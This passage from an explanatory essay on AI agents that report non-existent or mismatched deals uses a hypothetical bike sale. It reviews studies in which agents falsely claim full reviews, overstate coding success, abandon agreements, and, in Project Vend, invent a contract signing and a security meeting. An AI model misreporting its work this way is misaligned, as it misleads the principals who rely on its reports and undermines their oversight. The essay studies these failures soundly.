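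*Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, a blog post, argues that AI summaries leave things out much more often than they invent them, which is a fair objection to focusing on invented details. It cites a study of 35 meetings in which 97% of an older model's summaries omitted something. That may be true of meetings in general, but in a negotiation an omission can make it look as if the parties reached a deal. Without the remark about the battery price, the bike transcript consists of an offer, "Great, we're close!", "Perfect, all set for the weekend" and "Wonderful, see you then". Most readers would call that a sale, even though none of it is invented.

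Researchers who evaluate summaries have begun to list these errors separately. A checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes checks for summaries that present tentative plans as firm agreements and for summaries that claim a joint agreement when only one participant expressed it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) distinguishes fabricated details from omitted qualifiers in summaries of financial texts. Ben's agent would make both errors about the battery by leaving out that the price was still open and giving it as €150.

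### Reports that claim more than the work

A dropped condition explains why an open point vanishes, but not why the agents also announce a finished deal. Reporting more success than the work or the record supports is called overclaiming. Two studies from 2026 measured it in agents that review files and write software.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on five review tasks. The agents had to plan a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each set of files was short enough for the models to take in at once, so they could have read everything. The researchers also asked the agents to say how they had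 scoped their review, which gave them an obvious place to admit any gaps.

Smyth and colleagues then compared each report with the log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as touched if the agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. In total, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading.

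| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
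| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of explicit false claims, but in most of its incomplete reviews it didn't mention the gap. For a principal who wants to know whether anything is still open, that omission has much the same effect as a false claim.

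The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted errors in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and another Claude model classified the reports. The percentages therefore don't describe agents in general, and Smyth and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

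Smyth and colleagues start their explanation with training, where developers reward a model for results that look successful. On easy tasks, the model does the work and reports it. When a task is long or tedious, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it is done. They consider two ways this could lead to overclaiming. The graders in training may be unable to tell a false claim from finished work, and so reward both. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished what it reported, so it never learned that finishing mattered more than saying it had finished.

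They tested neither version. OpenAI did attribute false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported that it reduced the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Perhaps the remedy works for impossible tasks but not for tedious ones, or perhaps the graders were only part of the cause.

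Under the training explanation, a grader who sees only the final message about the bike sale will prefer "You're getting the bike on Saturday" to "Ben's agent still has to check the battery price". This is plausible, but still a guess about how developers train negotiating agents.

### What real coding sessions add

Agents also overclaim in everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents in public projects. It classifies 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success, including 110 that overstated how complete the work was.

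Every claim in that collection was already unfaithful, so the 69.3% describes what kind of false claim agents make but not how often they make one. To measure frequency, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37.24%. That figure includes smaller errors, such as a wrong count, as well as overstated success.

The collection of admitted cases is also biased, since it contains only problems that a user noticed and an agent conceded, which leaves out false claims that nobody challenged. The developers had opted into logging their sessions, so they may not be typical users.

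The agents' behavior in these cases is more relevant to the bike sale than the percentages. Some agents had done real work and then overstated what it achieved. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims of this type, in which an agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. Ana's agent may make the same mistake by treating a friendly goodbye, which really is in the transcript, as proof of a sale.

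In another case, a delegated analysis suggested that one component of an audio program *might* not be receiving sound. The agent told the user that the component "doesn't carry audio data", which the evidence had not established. The hedge was lost before the finding reached the user, as it is when the battery price is reported to Ana.

### A contract signing that never took place

The agents in the bike sale misreport a real conversation, whereas an agent in Project Vend described conversations that had never taken place. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack.

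On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. In the overnight exchanges that followed, it claimed that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. According to Futurism, Claudius made this claim in reply to an Andon co-founder who had said it hallucinated a phone call.

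The next day, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to alert Anthropic's security team. Its private notes then described a meeting with security staff that Anthropic confirms never happened. According to the notes, the staff said that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

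The invented signing is the closest example in these sources to an agent reporting a contract that nobody made. Correcting an agent does not necessarily help, since Claudius responded to one correction with a more elaborate invention. The false entry in its notes could have done further harm. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius relied on its notes and might later have treated the entry as evidence of what had happened.

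The episode is weak evidence about ordinary negotiations. It involved one old model that had been running for a long time, and Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion. The set-up had also partly misled Claudius, whose instructions described email when it was using Slack. Nor does any brief explain where Sarah came from in the way that Ben's brief explains the €150. A less dramatic mistake resembles the bike sale more closely. For a time, Claudius supplied a practical detail that its transactions needed by telling customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

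### How far the findings apply to negotiation

The bike transcript has four messages and takes seconds to check. Many of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested had skipped tedious reading, so their rates may be too high for short negotiations. But Ana's agent, unlike a reviewer with files left to open, cannot finish the task by working harder, because it needs Ben's acceptance. If training does favour finished-sounding results, it will push the agent towards reporting a deal whenever the other side has not yet agreed, even in a short negotiation.

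What counts as a false report is also less clear in a negotiation. A log shows whether an agent opened a file, but someone has to judge whether "Wonderful, see you then" accepts an offer. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as overclaiming only if the agent's own evidence contradicts it. "Saturday" would not count, because it is compatible with "the weekend". Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish, and by that standard Ana's report is unfaithful. A study of negotiation reports that used the narrower definition would miss many of the invented terms that matter here.

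The summarisers in the dialogue studies also read finished conversations they had taken no part in, whereas a negotiating agent writes half of the transcript. Having taken part might give the agent a better idea of what it agreed to, although agents sometimes forget even their own proposals.

A further experiment by Smyth and colleagues comes a little closer to this position. They required six of the models to hand parts of a review to subagents, which are helper agents that report back to the main one. The main agents covered more files this way, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which warns that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An agent that relays a subagent's claim unchecked might do the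 same with a counterpart's "all set". However, trusting a subagent is less rash than trusting the other side, because the subagent works for the same principal.

Finally, a brief can help an agent report accurately. According to Ben's brief, the battery costs another €150. An agent that compared this line with the transcript would find that nobody had mentioned €150, and could tell Ben that the price was still open. If it instead copied the price without checking, it might report a term nobody had accepted. The studies of summaries and coding agents do not show which happens more often.

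## What happens when two agents' versions of a deal are compared?

Anyone who compares Ana's report with Ben's will quickly see that they don't match. Finding out how often agents produce such conflicting reports takes more work. Researchers would need to have two agents with different briefs negotiate in ordinary language and each write a private report to its own principal, then compare the reports with each other and with the transcript.

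The closest experiments each omit at least one of these steps. In some, researchers ask both agents what they agreed to, but the agents have no principal to report to. Others compare what agents promised with what they later did, or involve only one agent that could misreport. The oldest experiment makes the most direct comparison.

### Asking each side what it agreed to

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) made comparing the two versions of a deal part of the scoring in a negotiation game. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and chat about how to divide them. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, so a book that one wants badly may be worth nothing to the other. When one player marks the deal as agreed, both separately enter who gets what. If the two entries conflict, both players score zero.

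In the bike sale, Ana's agent might mark the deal as agreed after "all set for the weekend". It would enter €900 for the bike and battery on Saturday, while Ben's agent would enter €1,050 and Sunday. Both would score nothing because their entries differ, and nobody would need to decide whether "Wonderful, see you then" was an acceptance. But the rule compares the entries only with each other, so two matching reports of a deal that doesn't exist would earn full marks.

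Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these dialogues between people recruited online, and the entries matched in 80.1% of them. They also trained small neural networks on the dialogues. Depending on the training method, a network's entry matched a baseline network's in 87.9–94.4% of games and a human partner's in 57.2–76.5%.

In the other 19.9% of human dialogues, the players either entered different versions of the deal or gave up without one, which they could do after ten turns. Some people did enter conflicting splits, since Lewis and colleagues mention leaving those entries out of part of the training, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many.

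Refusals probably explain much of the variation between the networks. The network that matched the baseline most often (94.4%) matched people least often (57.2%). It also earned 8.0 points per deal with people, compared with 6.2 for the simplest network. This suggests that it bargained hard and its human partners sometimes walked away, which seems much more likely than that it repeatedly misreported what had been agreed.

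The paper also mentions a possible cause of premature agreement that is unrelated to a tendency to please. A network trained to imitate people tends to assign a higher probability to acceptance than to a counter-offer, because there are only a few common ways to say yes and the probability of a counter-offer is spread over many phrases. Today's models go through a lot of further training, so this effect may be much weaker in them.

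Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, applied the comparison to language models. Two agents negotiate, for example, a rental agreement. Before each message, an agent writes a private note listing the offers it would accept. To close the deal, both must use a fixed agreement phrase. Davidson and colleagues point out that both can use the phrase while their notes differ, and they treat such an agreement as invalid.

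| | The private notes match | The private notes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents use the phrase | "Hard" agreement | Invalid agreement |
| At least one agent does not | "Soft" agreement only | No agreement |

An invalid agreement is very close to false consensus, but the paper's summary of results reports only soft and hard agreement. Those results show that the agents often failed in the opposite way, by accepting the same terms without both saying so. This happened in 35% of games between two copies of Claude 2. Their notes matched in 61% of games, but both used the phrase in only 26%. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 (28% and 19%) and GPT-3.5 (46% and 40%).

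Davidson and colleagues also measured whether agents acted in line with their notes. They call an agent internally faithful if it doesn't make an offer worse for itself than it wrote in its notes that it would accept. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. External faithfulness compares an agent's offers with its own estimate of what the other side would accept, and scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Both measure consistency, so an agent can score well while being wrong about its counterpart. A low internal score is still a warning sign for reports, because an agent whose notes and messages disagree has two versions of its own position to draw on when it writes to its principal.

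These results also come from models that date from 2023 or earlier, playing games with only one or two issues to settle, and each GPT-4 result rests on about 15 runs. A list of acceptable offers is a different kind of text from a report that says "we have a deal".

### Agreeing on a plan and then ordering something else

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, a Stanford paper by Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), reports a larger experiment with more recent models. (This is a different Yao from the one who studied peacemakers and troublemakers.) Pairs of agents shared a stock of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent had its own budget and private projects, for example one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points.

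A game lasted four rounds. In every round, each agent could send up to five messages. The agents then submitted their orders separately and at the same time. If the combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither agent earned anything in that round. Otherwise, each earned points for the projects it could complete. Each agent then saw what the other had bought.

The researchers set the degree of conflict with a ratio, M/C. M is the highest score the two agents can reach together, and C is the sum of what each could earn if it planned for itself alone. At 1.0, both can have everything they want, while at 0.5 the best joint plan yields half of that sum. The researchers also varied whether an agent kept the same partner and whether the projects changed between rounds. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, over 720 games and 2,880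 rounds. They kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the facts, so weak arithmetic can't explain the failures.

The agents ordered more than the supply in 15.7% of rounds.

| Pair | Strong conflict (M/C = 0.5) | Some conflict (0.8) | No conflict (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
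| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

Under strong conflict, pairs of the same model ordered too much in 78.2% of rounds when they couldn't exchange messages and in 30.5% when they could. So these conversations produced usable agreements most of the time, whereas in the simulated housework, talking made agents less successful.

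Many of the remaining failures followed a conversation in which the agents had apparently settled who would take what. Yao and colleagues had a language model label each round, using "agreement abandonment" when an agent dropped what it had agreed to. The model applied that label to 492 rounds (17.1% of the total) and to 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents ordered too much.

About 450 rounds ended with an excessive order, and an agent had abandoned the agreement in 41.7% of those, or roughly 190. The other 300 or so cases of abandonment fell in rounds where the combined orders stayed within the supply. So when an agent abandoned the agreement, the game usually didn't penalise the pair for it.

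Yao and colleagues also read some of the transcripts themselves and found two recurring patterns. In "proposer amnesia", the agent that suggested a split later works out its order from scratch, never mentioning the split in its private reasoning. In the other, an agent proposes a plan, its counterpart accepts, and the proposer then orders whatever earns it the most points.

Proposer amnesia is the more worrying pattern for anyone who relies on an agent's report. The agent had written the agreement only a few messages earlier, and it could still see those messages. If it can ignore them when it places an order, it can probably ignore them when it writes to its principal. It would then have only its brief to work from, which contains what the principal hoped for.

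In another test, the researchers showed both agents all the projects from the start of 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini. The share of rounds in which an agent misjudged what its partner needed fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but agreement abandonment barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. Similarly, if Ana's agent could read Ben's brief, it would know that he wants €150 for the battery, but it might still lose track of what the two agents had agreed.

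The abandonment figures are rough because they depend on a model's labels, which Yao and colleagues treat as exploratory. When people labelled 40 of the rounds, Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the model was around 0.40 or higher for nearly every label. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.40 is modest. The share of rounds with excessive orders doesn't depend on the labels, because the game computes it directly.

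A more basic limitation is that the experiment compares what agents say with what they do. An agent might remember the agreement and break it on purpose, and an honest report from it would then match the transcript. Yao and colleagues do not separate deliberate defection from failures of understanding, which they leave to future work. Agents ordered too much far more often under strong conflict (24.7% of rounds) than under none (6.9%), which is consistent with deliberate cheating. But cheating that exceeds the supply earns nothing, and private reasoning with no trace of the agreement looks more like forgetting.

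Similar failures occur among teammates, where deliberate cheating is a poor explanation. *CooperBench* (2026) examines coding agents that work on software together. The agents told each other their plans, then failed to keep their commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. Teammates have little to gain from breaking promises, so poor tracking of commitments probably explains at least some of the abandoned deals in the Stanford game too.

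### Agents that fail to agree and know it

If agents usually recognised that they had no deal, false consensus would be rare however badly they negotiated. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. In its experiment, groups of four, eight or sixteen agents tried to settle on a single number between 0 and 50. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, the agents announced their numbers with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

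A run succeeded if all the agents finished on the same number and that number was one of those they had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Most failed runs stalled or ran out of time. Even when the researchers added agents instructed to sabotage the group, the others seldom stopped on an invalid result. If negotiating agents failed in the same way, their principals would usually hear that there was no deal yet.

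The game makes disagreement easy to see, though. Every agent states a number in every round, so an agent only has to check whether the numbers match before it votes. In the bike sale, neither agent named a price after the first message. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only two small models from one family and no group smaller than four. Their result suggests that agents can recognise that they have not agreed when the terms are in front of them in a fixed form, but it provides little evidence about free conversation.

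### An $8,553.92 gap in an advertising deal

Alkimi's *Agree. Transact. Verify* (2026) describes a simulated advertising deal that two AI agents negotiated and both confirmed, after which their records differed by $8,553.92. The other 90,201 deals in the paper are also simulated, and no money changed hands, so the paper does not quite supply the missing evidence.

| | Agreed by the agents | Buyer's record | Seller's record |
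|---|---|---|---|
| Price per thousand ad showings | $22.50 | $22.75 | $22.06 |
| Number of showings | 5,437,923 | 5,575,458 | 5,363,299 |
| Value of the deal | about $122,353 | $126,841.88 | $118,287.96 |

The buyer's agent offered $22.50 and the seller's agent accepted at once. By the tests for false consensus, this is a real deal that both sides recorded wrongly. The gap in their records arose because the simulation's designers set an initial recording error of 1–2% for each term, not because either agent misremembered the price. These errors then grew as agents based later decisions on their own records.

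Alkimi defends the setting by arguing that separate computer systems round numbers differently, use different categories and record times with different precision. It based the size of the error on the discrepancies that the advertising industry tolerates when companies reconcile their books. These problems are real, but they don't explain this deal well. Ordinary rounding doesn't turn $22.50 into $22.75, and the buyer's number of showings is 2.5% too high, slightly outside the stated range.

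The same objection applies to the headline result that separate records disagreed in 95.3% of deals. Alkimi counted a deal as divergent if the records differed on any of eight terms. If each side's record of each term receives its own small error, the two records will differ somewhere in nearly every deal. When both agents used one shared record, the figure fell to 0.19%, but a single record has no second version to conflict with. Alkimi describes the zero gap as a structural property rather than a statistical finding. The company sells shared records under the name Deal Sheets, and its chief executive and chief technology officer wrote the paper.

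The failures that Alkimi attributes to hallucination by the agents are less prominent in its results but more relevant to Ana and Ben. The simulations, whose agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4, produced 440 of these failures with separate records and 499 with the shared one. Alkimi sets them aside as engineering problems that better models and prompts can solve. But they are the only failures in the comparison that came from the agents rather than from the bookkeeping, and sharing a record did not reduce them.

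### What happened when people collected the goods

Agents have also closed many deals over real belongings. In December 2025, for Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade for them for a week. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and their agent used the answers as its brief. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without checking back with anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and treated one as real. In that version, the agents all used Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

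Anthropic reports no case in which two people arrived at a handover expecting different things. That is encouraging, because a seller who expected $65 for a folding bike and a buyer who expected to pay $55 would have found out when they met. But Anthropic also doesn't say that anyone looked for mismatches, and colleagues could have let a small one pass without comment. Even if someone had checked all 186 deals and found no mismatch, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases).

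The set-up also made false consensus less likely than in the bike sale. Once two agents agreed, they drew up the deal and confirmed the trade as a separate step. A published example shows a deal label with the date and both names. Anthropic then compiled what had sold and at what price, and showed participants the results of all four markets. The employees apparently didn't have to rely on their own agent's private account of a deal.

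The agents did sometimes invent things. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and while the agents were arranging it, one apologised for a late reply and explained that it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online, and warns that such inventions would be a risk outside an experiment. The invented move did no harm because it wasn't one of the deal's terms. The agents agreed on the outing, and the people and the dog went on it.

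Experiments with the newest models often rule out mismatches by design. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one of its games, two agents swap resources after a free conversation, and an acceptance carries out the exchange immediately. Because the software makes the trade, the two sides can't come away with different versions of it. That rule is sensible for measuring how information affects trade, which was the purpose of the study. GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the possible gains when each agent knew how the other ranked the resources, but a high score in this game doesn't show how a model would describe a deal to its principal.

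### When an agent misstates an offer to its principal

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to studying an actual report. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, lets agents pause a negotiation and ask a simulated principal for approval. Liu counted how often an agent requested approval for an amount the other side had not offered. In the bike sale, Ben's agent would do this if it asked him to approve €150 for the battery when Ana's agent had never offered that.

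The rate was between 0% and 7% of negotiations for 16 of the 17 open models. It was 27% for gpt-oss-20b, which also had much more trouble than the others producing replies in the required format. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they include honest requests for permission to propose an amount of the agent's own.

These requests come in the middle of a negotiation, and a mistake in one is less final than a false "you've got the bike". The other side in Liu's benchmark is a script with fixed rules and no principal, so the benchmark can show one agent misinforming the person it works for, but it can't produce two false reports of the same deal.

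### How often both agents would be wrong

The same restriction applies to the overclaiming rates for file reviews and coding sessions, since they describe one agent's reports. False consensus requires two false reports, and a rate for one agent doesn't determine how often both agents report falsely in the same negotiation.

The arithmetic for overlooked terms also applies to false reports of a deal. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of reporting a deal after a negotiation in which neither accepted an offer. Both will do so in 9% of these negotiations if their errors are independent, and in 30% if the same transcripts mislead both. The figure could in principle be zero, if no transcript misled both agents.

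The agents don't have to influence each other to end up well above 9%. Imagine that a third of these transcripts are vague, like the one in the bike sale, and the rest are clear. Each agent wrongly reports a deal 80% of the time after a vague conversation and 5% of the time after a clear one. That still averages out at 30% for each agent:

⅓ × 0.80 + ⅔ × 0.05 = 0.30

Now let the two agents write their reports separately, so that for any given transcript their errors are independent. Both are wrong in

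⅓ × 0.80² + ⅔ × 0.05² ≈ 0.215

or 21.5% of cases. This is more than twice the 9% that comes from multiplying the averages. The errors coincide because a transcript that is hard for one agent to read is usually hard for the other.

A principal would instead want to know how often a deal that both agents report is false. This also depends on how many negotiations end without a deal. The last column of the table assumes that 20% do, and that agents always report real deals as deals.

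| How the errors are related | Both report a deal when there is none | Share of jointly reported deals that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 2.2% |
| Vague transcripts mislead both agents | 21.5% | 5.1% |
| The agents are always wrong together | 30% | 7.0% |

All of the inputs are invented. The share of false deals more than triples from the first row to the last, even though the agents' individual error rate is the same in every row. Nobody could tell which row applies by testing one company's agent by itself.

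The Stanford game gives some indirect evidence on this point because it includes both same-model and mixed pairs. If different models make different mistakes, a mixed pair should do better than the average of the two same-model pairs. Mixed pairs did so in all nine comparisons that the results allow. Under strong conflict, for instance, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini ordered too much in 30.0% and 22.7% of rounds when each played against itself, but in only 10.6% when they played each other. Another possible reason is that many scenarios had several equally good solutions, and two copies of one model may have chosen the same resources.

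Debates between agents also suggest that copies of a model share weaknesses. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors in 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, programming and other subjects. The agents agreed too early in 71% of these debates, compared with 20% of a sample of successful ones. Teams built from a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents in single-model teams coordinate easily but have the same blind spots.

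Those agents were working on one problem for one user, not for principals on opposite sides, so the comparison with a sale is loose. But it still gives a reason to doubt the 9% when Ana's and Ben's agents run on the same model. Their briefs would tend to make the reported terms differ, but both agents would judge the same four friendly messages with the same habits, so either both would take "Wonderful, see you then" as a yes or neither would.

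## Why would neither person notice until later?

Suppose the agents finish negotiating over the cargo bike on a Wednesday. Ana's agent reports that she will get the bike and the battery for €900 on Saturday, and Ben's agent reports that he will get €1,050 on Sunday. Each person appears to have got exactly what they asked for, so neither has a reason to look further.

If an agent fills gaps in its report from its principal's brief, the false report will read better than an accurate one. Learning that the battery price was still open would have annoyed Ana, but she would also have asked a question. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal did not notice when their agents had struck worse deals for them, even though those deals were real.

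Ana and Ben each receive only their own agent's report, and they have a good reason not to swap them. A report may repeat private details from the brief, such as the most Ana would pay, and she would not want Ben to read that while the sale could still fall through.

### Two sincere yeses

When only one agent reports a false agreement, the other side's next message tends to reveal the error. If Ben's agent had correctly told him that the price of the battery was still open, he would have told it to ask for €150, and its next message would have contradicted what Ana's agent had told her. If Ana had written to Ben first about collecting the bike, he would have replied that he didn't know of any deal.

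When both agents report a deal, each treats its task as finished and sends no more messages. Ana and Ben may still talk to each other, but Ben, the person best placed to correct Ana, also believes they have a deal and will say so if she asks.

| What the agents report | Answers to "Do we have a deal?" | Result of comparing the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's agent reports a deal | Ana says yes, Ben says no | Ben has no agreed terms to compare |
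| Both report a deal on different terms | Both say yes | Price, battery and day differ |
| Both report the same non-existent deal | Both say yes | No difference |

In the second case, the mismatch comes out only if one person states the terms, for instance by writing "€900 with the battery, Saturday at ten". People who think their agents have settled everything have little reason to write that. In the third case, even stating the terms wouldn't reveal the problem, and only the transcript would show that nobody accepted an offer.

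Ben's yes may be very weak evidence. With the invented figures used earlier to compare the agents' errors, 7.0% of the deals that Ana's agent reports would be false. A yes from Ben lowers that risk to 2.2% if the two agents' errors are independent, but the risk stays at 7.0% if the agents are always wrong together. Ana can't tell how the errors are related, and she will probably feel reassured either way.

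### Envoys who misled two rulers

Rulers who negotiated through envoys faced a similar problem. In 1592 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the overlord of Japan, invaded Korea, aiming to conquer China. China's Ming dynasty sent troops to help the Koreans, and by 1593 Japan and China were negotiating.

Craig, in *Visions of China, Korea, and Japan in the East Asian War 1592-1598*, describes two very different pictures of what Hideyoshi wanted. The Ming minister of war had heard that he wanted China to recognise him as King of Japan and grant him a limited right to trade. The terms Hideyoshi's own representatives proposed treated the Ming as a friendly neighbour and Korea as his vassal.

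The chief negotiators were Shen Weijing for the Ming and Konishi Yukinaga for Japan. According to Craig, both knew that the rulers were unlikely to agree on several key points, so they filtered the other side's demands in their reports. They hoped to push the peace through by presenting each side with compromises already in place. The talks collapsed in 1596, and in 1597 Hideyoshi ordered a second invasion.

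The Korean court had no part in these talks. Kim explains in *Contacts between Korean and Japanese Frontline Commanders during the Imjin War* that nobody told its officials what Shen and Konishi were discussing. The court sent a monk, Yujeong, to Konishi's rival Katō Kiyomasa, partly to find out. Unlike Ana and Ben, the Koreans knew they were missing something, so they looked for a second source.

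An earlier episode in Craig's account resembles the sale with two spare batteries. Before the war, the Sō family, who lived off trade between Korea and Japan, handled most of Hideyoshi's dealings with the Korean court and tried to offend neither side. Korea sent what it regarded as a friendly embassy, but Hideyoshi took it as tribute from a vassal. Both sides could have confirmed that the embassy had arrived and still disagreed about what it meant.

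Shen and Konishi misled their rulers on purpose, but false consensus can arise without any intent to deceive. An envoy who deceives two courts knows what he is hiding and has to keep them from comparing notes. Ana and Ben could discover the mistake at any time by calling each other, and neither agent has a reason to stop them, but they don't see the need.

### When each mismatch comes to light

A mismatch over a term usually stays hidden until somebody has to act on that term. The table lists when people typically discover each mismatch, though a chance remark could reveal any of them sooner.

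| Term | When the mismatch comes to light | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | At the missed meeting | Ana rings the bell on Saturday and Ben is away |
| Price | At payment or on the invoice | Ben asks for €1,050 and Ana has brought €900 |
| What is included | At the handover | Ben keeps the spare battery until Ana pays extra |
| Scope of a job | At delivery | A decorator has painted the walls, but the client also expected the ceilings |
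| Cancellation terms | When someone cancels | A customer expects her deposit back and the hotel keeps it |
| Warranty | When something breaks | A buyer asks for a free repair and the seller refuses |

Ana and Ben may discover only part of the problem with the bike sale on Saturday. Ana rings Ben from his doorstep, he says he was expecting her on Sunday, and they laugh about it and settle on Sunday. A mix-up over a day is so ordinary that neither of them thinks to check the price, so the €150 difference goes unnoticed for another day.

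People may never notice the last two kinds of mismatch, since many customers don't cancel and many products don't break. The number of complaints would therefore understate how often agents leave people with different versions of a deal.

When the mismatch surfaces, it can also look like bad faith. When Ben asks for another €150, Ana thinks he is raising the price now that she has come to collect, while Ben thinks she is trying to get a battery for free. Each has a report that supports their side, and unless they open the transcript, they are more likely to suspect each other than their own agents.

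### What the delay costs

While they wait, both of them turn down alternatives, which is sensible given what their agents reported. Suppose that on Thursday someone offers Ben €1,000 for the bike and battery. He declines because he thinks Ana is paying €1,050. The same day, Ana passes up a similar bike with a spare battery for €950 because she thinks she is getting Ben's for €900.

By Sunday, both of those chances are gone. If Ben accepts €900, he is €100 worse off than if he had sold to Thursday's buyer. If Ana pays €1,050, she has spent €100 more than the other bike would have cost her. If neither gives way, Ben still has his bike and Ana has nothing to ride. In a real but bad deal, one principal's loss is often the other's gain, but here both can lose while people outside the negotiation gain.

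The risk grows with the delay. Suppose Ben has a 10% chance each day of receiving an offer he would have taken if he had known there was no deal. The chance that he turns down at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, after three days, and 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, after thirty. People may also lose by acting on the report. Ana may sell her old bike, and in a larger deal a company may hire staff or cancel another supplier.

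### How well do people check an agent's work?

Ana could prevent much of this by reading the transcript, if she has access to it. But experiments with other kinds of work suggest that people often miss an agent's mistakes even when they have everything they need to find them.

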